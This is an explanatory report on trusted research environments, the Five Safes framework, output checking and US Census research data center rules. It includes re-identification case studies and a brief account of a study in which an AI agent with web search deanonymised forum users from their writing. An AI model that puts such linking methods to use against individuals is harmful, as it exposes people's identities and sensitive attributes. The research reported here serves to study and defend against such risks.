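# Trusted research environments, the Five Safes and output checking, and their use for AI safety findings

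## What is a trusted research environment for?

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure facility, physical or remote, where approved users can analyse confidential data but cannot remove it. Staff check every result before it leaves. Statistical offices, health services and universities run TREs under various names, including secure lab, safe haven, data enclave and secure data environment. They all aim to let people learn from confidential information without taking it away.

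The confidential material is usually a file of microdata, meaning records about single people, households or firms rather than totals or averages. An example is a tax office's file with one row per company. The data custodian is the body that holds the file and is responsible for protecting it. An output is anything a user asks to take out of the environment, such as a table, a graph, code, notes or a machine learning model trained on the records.

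Advanced AI has added a second kind of secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. Tests of a dangerous model may also turn up hazardous details, such as a working attack on a computer network or a recipe for a pathogen. A regulator may well need to know that a model can produce such details without needing to see them. This resembles the statistical problem, except that a finding about one model can't conceal its subject among many others, as a figure about ten thousand patients can.

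### Why removing names is not enough

The obvious alternative to a trusted research environment is to delete the names and publish the file. In the National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024), a US expert panel calls deleting names necessary but insufficient, because an outsider can match the remaining details against another file that includes names.

In 1997, Massachusetts was preparing to share medical data about state employees, with names removed but date of birth, gender and five-digit postal code left in. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney recalls working out that these three details could single people out. With 365 birthdays, two genders and a lifespan of about 78 years, there are 56,940 possible combinations, but an average US postal code has only about 25,000 residents, so many people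 must be the only one in their area with their combination. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge for $20, looked up the state's governor, William Weld, and found that his details were unique both on the list and in the medical data.

Not everyone thought such cases mattered much. According to Sweeney, the law professor Paul Ohm argued that useful data can never be truly anonymous, while the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz argued that no actual re-identification had occurred and that earlier claims were overstated. Sweeney had re-identified people in several other files since the Weld case, and set out to answer the doubters with a new experiment. Washington State was selling a $50 file of virtually all hospital stays in the state during 2011, with 648,384 records and no names or street addresses. *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) started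 with local newspaper stories about people taken to hospital after crashes, assaults and similar incidents.

A typical news story gave a name, an age, a home town, a hospital and a date. Sweeney looked up each person in commercial public-records services to get a date of birth and postal code, and translated the incident into hospital diagnosis codes. The state's file gave only the month of discharge and the length of stay, but from these she could narrow the admission date to a window of about a month. She then searched for records that fitted, and counted a match only when exactly one did. Of 81 people in the news, 35 (43 percent) had exactly one fitting record, 21 had two or more, and 25 had none.

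A reporter then telephoned some of the people concerned. He reached eight, and all confirmed that the record was theirs. According to the later article, a third party verified every match, but the 2013 paper supports only these eight. Ten of the 35 records contained something the newspaper had not printed and the patient might not have wanted known, such as a venereal disease or drug dependency, although most of those ten had been in a road accident.

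The 43 percent is a rate among people whose misfortunes had been reported in newspapers, not among all patients in the state. The file also gave full postal codes, and months as well as years. The federal standard for public medical data would not have allowed that much detail, but it did not bind the states. Sweeney concedes that a less detailed file would have made patients harder to identify and been somewhat less useful for research. But an employer or a creditor often knows as much about a person's hospital stay as a newspaper does, and could run the same search.

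Such searches have since become much cheaper, and they no longer need tidy columns of data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times, for $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers point out that people who link their accounts in public are easier to find than most. They also tried 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic, and judged that the agent had identified nine. The result matters to any custodian who holds free text, such as doctors' notes. The paper is also a small example of the second kind of secret,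 because the researchers reported what the attack achieved but withheld the agent, the exact prompts and the tool settings to prevent misuse.

### Being recognised and being found out

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of disclosure that can occur when a custodian releases information. Identity disclosure occurs when someone links a particular person or firm to a particular record. Attribute disclosure occurs when someone learns something new about a person or firm, which the National Academies glossary notes can happen with or without an identification. The Washington experiment produced both, because Sweeney first linked a name to a record and then read the diagnoses in it.

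Attribute disclosure on its own is less intuitive, and it is why even a table of totals needs checking. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019), a guide by staff of British secure facilities, gives an example in which an industry has only two companies and a published table puts their total turnover at £1,000,000. Company A subtracts its own turnover of £400,000 and learns that its rival's is £600,000. Company A never saw a record and did not need to work out who its rival was. If the industry had a third company, the subtraction would give only the combined turnover of the other two.

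*Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistical office (CBS), notes that even an empty cell in a table can disclose information. If a table shows a small department's staff by pay band and every band but the highest is empty, anyone who knows that a neighbour works there also knows that the neighbour's pay is in that band, even though no row of data has been matched to a person.

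The person trying to identify someone in the data may also be a family member. *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board* (McKenna, 2019) describes a 1990s survey in which the Bureau asked 12- to 17-year-olds about sex, alcohol and drugs and promised them confidentiality. Staff wanted to publish two files without names, one on the teenagers and one on their households. The files shared several variables, so a parent who recognised their household in one could have found their child's answers in the other. The Bureau's review board refused, and the teenagers' file went only to the secure research centers, which McKenna calls a great disappointment for many people.

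### What a custodian can choose

Refusing all access would protect the teenagers but waste the survey. Short of that, a custodian has three broad options: publish an open file, offer a download under licence, or keep the records in a secure environment and have users access them there. Washington State adopted a version of all three after Sweeney's experiment. Anyone can now download summary tables, anyone who pays $50 and signs an agreement can get a reduced file, and only applicants who pass a review can get all the original fields.

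The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) has released the same census in all three ways, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The figures below cover the files about individuals and come from the ONS guide to its Census 2021 samples for England and Wales.

| | Open file | Licensed download | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Number of variables | 19 | 87 or 89 | 189 |
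| Smallest area shown | Region | Region, or an area of at least 120,000 people | Single local authority |
| What the user must do | Download it | Register and accept a licence | Gain accreditation, train, and have a project approved |
| Where the data end up | Anywhere | On the user's own system | In the controlled environment |

The open file takes almost no effort to use, but it leaves out a great deal of detail. It has only 19 variables and no area smaller than a region, except that London is split in two, so it is useful mainly for teaching. ONS suggests that users consider whether other census products would suit them better.

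The licensed file is a compromise that leaves out details some researchers need. ONS left every household of more than eight people out of the licensed household sample, because such households are too easy to recognise. It also replaced each person's ethnic group with a note of whether the household's members share one. The file is therefore of little use to a researcher who studies large families, or marriages between particular ethnic groups. The custodian also gives up some control, because nobody checks the results. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, observe that a custodian who licenses a download can have some confidence in the users but must allow for a good deal of uncontrolled error.

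A secure environment preserves the detail in the data, since the custodian need do little more than remove names and other direct identifiers. It is less convenient for users, who must apply, train, work where and how the custodian permits, and then wait for somebody to check each output. This would not work for everyone. Users of the UK Data Service, the national archive for social and economic data, made 76,171 downloads of open and safeguarded (licensed) data in the year to March 2026, according to its *Beyond 10,000*. Staff probably could not check the results of that many analyses by hand. A TRE makes sense for questions that less detailed files cannot answer, and a sensible custodian will usually offer more than one way to access data.

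All three options carry some risk. The National Academies panel says that any release of useful data poses some risk to confidentiality, and that how much risk to accept is more a policy decision than a statistical one.

### Where the facilities came from

*Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the U.S. Census Bureau's history covering 1790 to 2002, reports that the law required the first US census-takers to post their returns in public places so that people could correct mistakes. Confidentiality depended on legal protection, which came piecemeal and covered businesses sooner than individuals. In 1920 a government lawyer's opinion likened the census director to "a custodian or guardian" of the information, but it still allowed the director to disclose what individuals had told the census, which the Justice Department wanted for deportation cases.

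By the later twentieth century the rules were strict, and economists complained instead that they could not get at the data. In 1982 the Bureau set up its Center for Economic Studies to give researchers restricted access to its records on manufacturing firms. The center was at the Bureau's headquarters in Maryland, and moving there for the length of a project was often too expensive. So the Bureau worked with the National Science Foundation and local institutions to open research data centers closer to researchers, in Boston in 1994, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1997 and in California in 1999. By 2002 it had seven.

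At the beginning of 2003, the board of ONS in Britain received a proposal for a "virtual" research data centre, where academics would analyse sensitive microdata under controlled conditions. The proposal came with a scheme that sorted the controls into projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 ONS had added a fifth heading, for the data themselves, and the scheme became the framework now known as the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie trace its spread to statistical offices in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Mexico and Norway, and into health data, where the Scottish Safe Havens and the SAIL Databank in Wales use the same terms to describe their arrangements.

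Much of the growth in trusted research environments is now in health. The UK government established the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in 2025 to widen approved researchers' access to National Health Service records. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million in December 2026 for eleven projects, all of which will analyse their data in secure environments. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' wider records. Another will compare children's treatment across fourteen hospitals and help prepare for a national network of secure environments for paediatric data. Linked records are valuable because they contain so much detail about each patient, which also makes it risky to let researchers download them.

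### One project from start to finish

Suppose an economist wants to know how the closure of a large factory affected smaller manufacturers nearby. Under the US procedure, as the Census Bureau described it in 2002, she first talks informally to staff at a research data center, who tell her which kinds of result are likely to raise disclosure problems. She then writes a proposal that names the records she needs, the sample she will draw and the outputs she hopes to take away. The Bureau considers whether the work requires confidential data, whether it is sound and feasible, what it might disclose, and whether it could benefit the Bureau's own programs, which the law requires. If the Bureau approves, she takes the training and swears an oath of non-disclosure, which binds her as it binds the Bureau's employees. She works in a locked office, without her laptop, on computers that have no Internet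 connection and do not let her copy data to a disk. She can run whatever analyses the project calls for, but she may not browse the records out of curiosity. After some months she asks to take out a table of turnover by industry and county. A Bureau employee stationed at the center checks it and finds a cell with only two firms in it, like Company A and its rival. She merges that industry with a similar one and submits the table again. The employee looks for other ways the table might give a firm away, finds none, and releases it. She can now publish the table without the records leaving the secure system. The Bureau tells applicants at the outset that it cannot guarantee the release of any particular output.

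## What are the Five Safes, and do they make data safe?

The economist studying the factory closure met five kinds of control. The Census Bureau judged her proposal, trained her and swore her in, put her in a locked office, settled which records she could use, and checked her table before she took it away. The Five Safes framework gives each kind of control a name and a question. The website Five Safes has the current wording, which runs roughly as follows:

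- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? A custodian can require a written proposal and have experts scrutinise it.
- Safe people: will the users handle the data properly? A custodian can make training compulsory and withdraw access from anyone who breaks the rules.
- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes? A custodian can cut the computers off from the Internet and log what each user does.
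- Safe data: how much could the records themselves disclose? A custodian can delete names and replace addresses with regions.
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal something confidential? A checker can read every table and hold back one with only two firms in a cell.

The most severe control under one of the Five Safes may not be the most effective. In *Five Safes*, the 2016 working paper that became the most cited description of the framework, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton observe that threats of prosecution have little effect on researchers. They knew of no statistical office that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher. Researchers take the loss of data or funding much more seriously.

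### From four headings to five

The 2003 ONS scheme had no heading for data because ONS devised it for a laboratory that held identified records. Desai and colleagues date the fifth heading, for data, to 2007, when ONS wanted to cover files with some or all of the identifying detail removed. ONS could then use the scheme to describe everything it released, including open data.

For years people called the Five Safes the ONS security model, or the VML security model after the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, where ONS first used it. Desai and colleagues credit the present name to an unknown person who searched Google's New Zealand site for "felix ritchie Five Safes" in 2013, but according to a page on the Five Safes website, the data lab at Statistics New Zealand came up with it. Americans often spoke of a "portfolio approach" instead and usually left out safe data, because the facility that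 popularised the idea in the US had adopted the four-part version.

### Scales, not pass marks

Desai and colleagues meant "safe" as a scale, although the word suggests a test that a project or person either passes or fails. When deciding which projects to allow, for example, a data custodian can impose no restrictions, record who the users are, work through a checklist of legal and ethical requirements, or have experts examine each application. Expert review, the strictest option, costs the most and may block valuable research that would have done no harm. Desai and colleagues make the point with a kebab van, which does not need a Michelin star to satisfy people leaving a nightclub, and earning one would be expensive.

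Custodians design the five controls separately but judge them together. For example, a statistical office deciding whether epidemiologists may use a dataset might be told that it depends on the facility. Desai and colleagues consider this answer confused, because the ethics of the research do not change with the computers it runs on. The office should settle the ethical question by assuming that a suitable facility exists, and leave the facility to the people who build it. If no such facility exists, the office should refuse the whole plan, although the research would still be a proper use of the data.

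This division of labour lets lawyers, trainers and IT staff each work on their own part. Green and Ritchie stress that security comes from reviewing the parts together afterwards, for instance by checking whether the training still makes sense given the computer system the designers chose.

### One dataset released in three ways

Green and Ritchie illustrate the joint judgement with one dataset that a custodian could put on the Internet, license for download, or keep in a secure facility. The table shows how much control the custodian has under each heading.

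| | Open file | Licensed download | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some: online application | High: application with human review |
| People | None | Some: licence | High: compulsory training |
| Settings | None | Some: online guidance | High: isolated environment |
| Outputs | None | None | High: staff review every output |
| Data | Very high: full anonymisation | High: for example, little geographical detail | Minimal: removal of direct identifiers |

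An open file can be protected only through the data itself, whereas a secure environment relies mostly on the other four controls. The ONS census samples follow this pattern.

Desai and colleagues conclude that a custodian should normally adjust the data only after setting the other controls. Those controls take time or money, but removing detail from the data limits the research that anyone can do. One custodian disagreed and rejected a paper entitled "Safe use, not safe data" because, in its view, data must always be safe. By that standard, no secure environment could hold records detailed enough to identify people, although secure environments exist to hold such records.

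The ratings are rough, and experts can disagree about where a control belongs. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, rate similar releases but count the protection of an open file under outputs, because they treat the published file as an output. They also rate a fourth arrangement, in which researchers work on artificial records. The Census Bureau built such a file from a household income survey linked to earnings records. Approved researchers wrote their analyses on the artificial file, and the Bureau ran the code on the real one and reviewed the results before releasing them. For this arrangement, Bailie and Gong rate the custodian's control as high for projects and outputs and medium for people, settings and data.

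### Does "safe" mean anything?

The most thorough critique of the framework is *Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020), by two computer scientists and a former privacy commissioner in Australia. They argue that perfect safety exists only at useless extremes, such as admitting nobody or deleting the data, and that every other level of safety is a point on a scale nobody has defined. An organisation could therefore adopt the Five Safes and declare its data safe even if outsiders could easily re-identify the people in it.

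They would prefer custodians to state when protection will fail, as cryptographers do when they rate a key of a given length as secure until a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength. They also object that the framework does not favour strong technical measures such as encryption or differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any result can depend on one person's record).

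Green and Ritchie reply that these critics attack a straw man by treating "safe" as an absolute standard and then showing that no such standard is possible. They are right about what the framework's designers meant, since the 2016 paper explicitly describes a scale. But Culnane and colleagues also object that the scale has no defined levels. Green and Ritchie agree that it has none, but they consider this a strength.

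Their main argument is that any number would be spurious. Software can calculate the chance of re-identifying someone in a file to many decimal places, but only after an analyst has guessed what an attacker already knows, how much time the attacker has, and what other data will appear in future. No calculation covers the chance that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive information. The benefit of a project and the strength of a password system also have no common unit for comparison. And people tend to trust numbers regardless of their quality. They recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the public debated whether the infection rate R0 was above or below one, but hardly anyone outside science discussed the uncertainty in the estimate.

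This is a good case against a single safety score, but it is less convincing against minimum standards, which do not need a common unit. Green and Ritchie themselves describe a proposal for "red lines", under which custodians must fully anonymise any data they release without restriction.

### Can one control make up for another?

Steve McEachern, an Australian data archivist, compared the framework to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a stereo that turn some frequencies up and others down. Culnane and colleagues think a house of cards is a better comparison. They imagine a custodian that has not vetted a user properly and hopes to compensate with the other controls. A stricter project review does not help much, because a dishonest user can describe an innocent project and then do something else. A secure remote connection does not help much either, because the user can record the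 screen and extract the data from the images. Even in a locked room, a user can memorise a few facts about one person, and the output checker sees neither those facts nor the screen recording.

The framework's defenders have been inconsistent about whether the five dimensions are independent. Green and Ritchie say the framework very definitely does not assume this, and sensibly point out that a user's chance of making a mistake depends on the computer system, and the system's effectiveness depends on the user's training. Yet the 2016 paper, which Ritchie co-wrote, has a heading that reads "Dimensions are independent". The text around it adds "as far [as] possible" and explains that independence lets decision-makers take one issue at a time. That is a reasonable way to organise work, but it also means critics have a basis in the paper for saying that the framework assumes independence.

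The three-way comparison suggests that each metaphor is partly wrong. The open file has no control over people, but protection does not fail because the custodian has removed the sensitive detail. One weak control therefore need not undermine the rest. But the controls on projects, people, settings and outputs mostly get stricter together from one column to the next, and Desai and colleagues also observe that they tend to move together. In practice, custodians tighten all the other controls as a group when the data are more detailed. They do not usually give an untrained user the most detailed records and rely on a more secure setting to compensate.

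The point about recorded screens matters most for trusted research environments, since many now let users connect from their own offices. Culnane and colleagues accept that a physical secure facility can add a lot of protection if the custodian pays for constant auditing and output checks, but they think remote access is much weaker. Desai and colleagues are less worried. They report that most breaches by academics are mistakes, and that most of the rest come from researchers who ignore rules they find inconvenient, not from attempts to identify anyone. This is a reason to spend money on training and on systems that are easy enough to use. It is weaker evidence about deliberate theft, because a custodian is unlikely to find out if a user films a screen at home.

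### Box-ticking and the lack of evaluation

In 2019 Western Australia proposed to base its rules for sharing government information on the Five Safes. A group made up mostly of community leaders advised against this in *Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing for Western Australia* (Brennan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019). They said they could find no independent evaluation of whether the framework works. They pointed out that it gives nobody legal authority to disclose personal information, and can only help to manage the risk once a law has given that authority. They also argued that it treats risk as fixed when a project starts, although a user may become less trustworthy over time or a recipient may later link the data to another file. The group took advice from David Watts, who later co-wrote *Not fit for Purpose*, so the two critiques are not entirely independent.

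Green and Ritchie sum up this submission as a complaint about box-ticking, although the words "tick the box" come from Culnane and colleagues. Green and Ritchie accept that the Five Safes can become a box-ticking exercise, and they describe a hypothetical custodian that skips ethical review, hands the data to people it trusts, and leaves in all the detail because nobody in the office recognised anyone in it. That custodian has considered the five headings but protected almost nothing. Green and Ritchie blame the implementation rather than the framework, which is fair because no list of questions can make people answer them well. But this also means that going through the list is not evidence that the data are protected.

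They also find Brennan and colleagues inconsistent for calling the framework both rigid and vague. The two complaints are compatible, because a form can require five headings without giving any guidance on what to write under them.

The defenders have not answered the point about evaluation. Green and Ritchie count 96 references to the Five Safes in the academic literature of 2022, up from two in 2014, and list the countries and agencies that use it. They also mention reviews that used the five headings to assess a secure facility at the UK Data Archive and the Greek statistical office's data strategy. As Green and Ritchie describe them, these reviews did not test whether custodians who use the framework have fewer breaches than those who do not.

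The submission had less support for its claim that no privacy regulator anywhere appeared to have endorsed the framework. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, supported the state's plan to adopt the framework in its response to the same consultation (OAIC, 2019).

The framework allows a custodian to reassess changing risks each year but does not require it. Green and Ritchie partly agree with the critics on this point. They encourage the people they train to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems, and suggest that the idea of a "safe lifecycle" might help to connect the stages.

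### More safes, or projects first?

In 2019 the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, proposed adding five more "safes": safe organisations, lifecycle, outcomes, use and response, the last of which covers accidents. A British health data alliance proposed "safe return", which would let a hospital re-identify a patient when an analysis found something relevant to their care. Two other writers proposed "safe law" because, they argued, compliance with the law is an absolute requirement and no other control can make up for a lack of it.

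Green and Ritchie answer that each new safe blurs the existing ones. A custodian would struggle to separate projects from outcomes or use, and most organisations already consider a user's employer when they consider the user. They accept that a good custodian plans for breaches, but would include this in planning for people and IT. Culnane and colleagues also oppose extra safes, but because they think the framework is unsound and adding to it won't fix that.

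The reply works well against safe outcomes and safe use, but less well against safe response. The original five are mostly ways to prevent a breach, and a custodian could answer all five questions without deciding whom to contact after one. Green and Ritchie concede that a separate heading might force organisations to address how they would respond. Safe return is also more than a new kind of output, because its purpose would be to identify a patient, which output checking normally exists to prevent.

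Other writers would keep the five headings but deal with projects first. Ritchie and Tava's *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?* raises the idea in its title. One British group goes further and treats projects as a red line, so the other four questions do not arise unless there is an ethical basis for access. Green and Ritchie reply that the framework has no built-in order, and that in some projects the data come first because nobody can change them. That is true of the order in which people plan, but it does not answer the red-line argument, because stronger security cannot make an unlawful project lawful. At least for projects, then, part of the scale is pass or fail.

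### Privacy as a matter of norms

Custodians often accept more risk for a project of great public value. Bailie and Gong point out that this would make no sense if the Five Safes only measured risk, because a study's value does not make a leak less likely. They argue that the framework is also about what is appropriate. They connect it to contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may properly pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

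The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the people the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Bailie and Gong note that a secure environment involves two flows, first of records from the custodian to the researchers and later of results to the public. In the Five Safes, "people" are the recipients of the records, "data" and "outputs" describe the information in each flow, and "projects" and "settings" are among the conditions.

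The framework leaves out several things that the theory covers. None of the five headings covers who sends the results. With a licensed download, the researcher decides what to publish, whereas in a secure environment the researcher and the custodian may negotiate over it. The headings also don't distinguish between audiences, so a figure on a newspaper's front page counts the same as one deep in a policy document or one that a researcher gives only to a business lobby. Nor do they cover how the custodian got the data, although a statistical office may have obtained the records from a tax authority under quite different expectations.

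Bailie and Gong also suggest a way to avoid the dispute over how to add up five kinds of risk. Custodians could ask whether an arrangement meets accepted norms, and use surveys, interviews and focus groups to find out what those norms are. This would help custodians judge which projects the public will tolerate, but it would not help prevent a user from recording the screen. Patients may fully approve of a cancer study and still be harmed if one of the researchers copies their records.

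### How the framework became law

British law adapted to the framework gradually. When ONS devised the scheme, its business data came under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which provided only for using the data to produce totals. According to Green and Ritchie, ONS needed extensive legal negotiations before it could give researchers access. An Act of 2007 created a simpler route for "approved researchers". The Digital Economy Act 2017 then set principles for research access and established accreditation for projects, people, settings and outputs, all under the UK Statistics Authority. There is no accreditation for data, and custodians adjust the level of detail to suit the other four. This answers one of the objections from Western Australia, because the statute provides the legal authority and the Five Safes only organise the conditions.

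South Australia put the Five Safes into a state law in 2016. Australia's federal Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 set five "data sharing principles" for agencies that share data under it. Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), commenting on the bill, called the principles equivalent to the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie expected the federal scheme to become a benchmark for others.

According to iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*, an official review found Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 ineffective and blamed "fundamental" flaws in its design. Agencies had registered eight agreements under the Act, and by mid-2024 they had used it to create only one dataset, on disability. Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026) reports that the review made 15 recommendations and favoured keeping the Act with significant amendments.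 The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* records that the reviewer, Stephen King, delivered his report in November 2025 and that the government was considering its response. According to the department's terms of reference for the review, the Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless parliament extends it.

The law failed at its other purpose, getting agencies to share data, but none of this shows that data leaked or that the five principles protect data badly. Brennan and colleagues had warned Western Australia in 2019 that legislation alone would not make agencies share. They argued that agencies hold on to data because of their culture, their funding and their reluctance to expose errors. The state legislated anyway, and the bill that became the *Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024* required agencies to assess proposed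 sharing against principles drawn from the Five Safes.

### What "Five Safes compliant" can mean

One UK government organisation describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", which Green and Ritchie call meaningless. The framework sets no required level under any heading, so there is nothing to comply with. At most, the phrase can mean that the organisation has considered all five questions and can say what it does about each. It does not show that the controls are strong enough or that an outsider has inspected them.

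Compliance means more when a law or a standard sets the test. Green and Ritchie distinguish between fixed rules and principles. A fixed rule might require every figure in a table to represent a minimum number of people. Under a principle, that minimum would be a rule of thumb, and a researcher could appeal if a result was important and demonstrably revealed nothing about anyone. An outsider can easily verify that a custodian follows a fixed rule. A principle allows for unusual cases but relies on the judgement of the people who apply it, so laws based on principles depend heavily on accreditation. A facility accredited under the Digital Economy Act has at least met tests set by someone else. An unaccredited facility could tell the public more by publishing how it reviews projects, what training it requires, how users connect, which details it removes from the records and who checks the results.

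## Who may use a US research data center or a UK secure lab, and on what terms?

The US Census Bureau publishes most of the information about who may use its research data centers and on what terms, but it keeps some of its release rules secret. The network had seven sites in 2002 and has 37 today, according to the Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Universities and other research institutions host the sites, where researchers can study records from several federal agencies as well as the Bureau's own.

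Outside researchers get access as temporary staff of the Census Bureau. Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census, lets only sworn employees examine individual returns, but it also lets the Bureau swear in temporary staff to help with its work. In *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), the Bureau calls this position Special Sworn Status and warns that nobody has a right to it. This is why the economist's project had to benefit the Bureau's own programs, and why her oath bound her like an employee.

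### Getting a project approved in the US

At the informal stage, a center's administrator will probably ask for a two- or three-page summary, then help with several drafts of the full proposal. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) list 13 kinds of benefit that a project can offer. One is enough unless the project uses federal tax information. In that case it needs two from a shorter list of nine, and the Internal Revenue Service must also review the proposal. Most records about firms include tax information, so the economist studying the factory closure would need two.

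The first benefit is usually easy to find. Most proposals offer to describe the characteristics of the population, which covers almost any study that produces new estimates. The second often requires extra work on the data themselves. For example, some researchers have linked the Bureau's register of businesses to outside records of mergers and reported to the Bureau where the two disagreed. The rule probably affects what researchers do for the Bureau more than which questions they can ask.

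Other rules do restrict the questions researchers may study. The Bureau expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations, and it prohibits projects that bring in data showing which political party someone supports. It may also reject projects on sensitive topics or populations. These limits still apply in a secure room because they protect the Bureau's reputation with survey respondents as well as the records.

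Foreign nationals can apply on the same terms as citizens. All users of a center must live in the United States and have lived there for at least three of the past five years, which can exclude an American professor returning from a long post abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) adds that applicants must undergo a background investigation and give their fingerprints. Once admitted, they repeat security training every year.

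A typical project lasts three to five years. At the end, the researcher must give the Bureau at least one working paper, at least one technical report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work, and a certificate describing the benefits. The Bureau does not release the final results until it has the certificate.

### Inside the room

The Census Bureau keeps its confidential files on its own servers, not at the research data centers. Researchers at the centers analyse the records over a private network, using thin clients, which are computers without hard drives. They may not use laptops, tablets, USB drives, email or the Internet. Bureau staff must load any dataset that researchers want to add. Security cameras and an on-site administrator monitor the room, according to the Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*.

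Many of the rules cover what a researcher remembers or writes down. She may not remove handwritten notes or email an unreleased result from memory, even if she is sure it would pass review. Outside a secure facility, she may not discuss such a result even with a co-author who has sworn the same oath. Even revealing that a particular firm is in the data counts as a disclosure. With tax records, it would show that the firm had filed a return.

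The rule on mobile phones is looser than the others. Researchers may keep a phone with them and listen to music stored on it, as long as they do not call, text or browse. The Bureau must rely on the cameras, the administrator and the oath to prevent researchers from photographing a screen with their phones.

### Working from home

Some researchers can now connect from home, under conditions set out in the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*. A newcomer must first visit a center for a badge and an orientation, and begin the project in the lab. Every dataset in the project must be eligible for remote use. The researcher then nominates one workspace in her home, signs an agreement that sets out the penalties, and shows the workspace to an administrator by video at least once a year. If she moves, the Bureau suspends her access until it approves the new workspace.

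Most of the Bureau's own data are eligible for remote access, including most of the data it mixes with tax records. As of April 2025, six partner agencies did not allow remote access, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics. Culnane and colleagues argue that a user at home can record the screen, which fits these agencies' caution. An administrator can use an annual video call to confirm that the workspace is suitable, but the call does little to stop someone from bringing in a camera later. Requiring new users to work in the lab first may help more with honest mistakes, because they learn the rules with an administrator nearby.

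### Penalties

A researcher who discloses confidential information can be fined up to $250,000, imprisoned for up to five years, or both. The duty of confidentiality lasts for life. Title 13 still lists the maximum fine as $5,000. The Congressional Research Service says that a general federal law on fines may supersede that figure, while the Census Bureau tells researchers that the fine has gone up.

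For most users, the Bureau's internal penalties probably matter more than prosecution, because researchers worry more about losing access, according to Desai and colleagues. The penalties apply even when a researcher skips review for results that would have passed. For a first offence of that kind with the Bureau's own data, the researcher temporarily loses access and the Bureau writes to her, normally copying her head of department. After a second, she cannot apply for a new project for a year, and the university's president normally gets a letter. After a third, she is banned for life. If the release was an accident, the Bureau can choose not to send the first letter to her head of department, especially if she reported it herself, which gives researchers a reason to report their mistakes.

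If the released material was confidential, the Bureau immediately suspends the researcher's status and may ban her for life or refer the case for prosecution. It may also close a center that has two or more breaches within 12 months, so the host university has its own reason to supervise the center's users.

### One application form and fewer staff

Until December 2022, each US federal statistical agency had its own procedure for requesting confidential data. The Standard Application Process replaced these procedures with one website and form for the 16 agencies and units that the government recognises as statistical. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) manages it. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 317 applications in 2025, 1,191 since the launch, and 1,564 datasets in the catalogue. Some of these datasets are available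 outside the research data centers.

In 2025 agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application for one agency's data, against a limit of 84. Applications that involved several agencies took an average of 129 days, against a limit of 168. Requests that also need approval from outside the system, such as from a state government, have no time limit and have averaged 196 days since the launch.

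Despite these good averages, four agencies stopped or postponed applications during the year, and some reviews ran past the limit as a result. The National Center for Education Statistics paused applications in March 2025, the month the government dismissed all but three of the center's roughly 100 staff. A drug-use survey unit in the health department paused in June for lack of staff and planned to reopen in January 2026. The tax authority's statistics division postponed its annual application window because a freeze on personnel work had kept it from bringing in the researchers it approved the year before.

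The Bureau of Labor Statistics went further and in July 2025 suspended access to all its restricted datasets except six from its long-running surveys of young people. Those six attract about 80 percent of its applications, so most future applicants lost nothing. But the agency also cancelled projects already under way on the suspended data, apart from some on fatal injuries at work, which it allowed to continue until June 2026. Custodians seldom mention that researchers in a secure environment depend on the agency until it releases their last result, whereas those with a licensed download can keep working when the agency loses staff.

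Staff losses were widespread. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the American Statistical Association, compares staffing in fiscal years 2024 and 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lost about 20 percent of its employees, and the education center lost 88 percent. The Census Bureau lost about 19 percent by headcount, or 13 percent if part-time workers count as fractions of a post, but it was not among the agencies that paused applications. Seven agencies had begun hiring again by July 2026, though Pierson and colleagues judge that recruitment had barely begun to make up for the losses.

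Some data also disappeared for less clear reasons. *Changes in Federal Data Access* (2025), a review by New York City's Independent Budget Office, listed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's records as unavailable through the centers and the status of the program as unknown.

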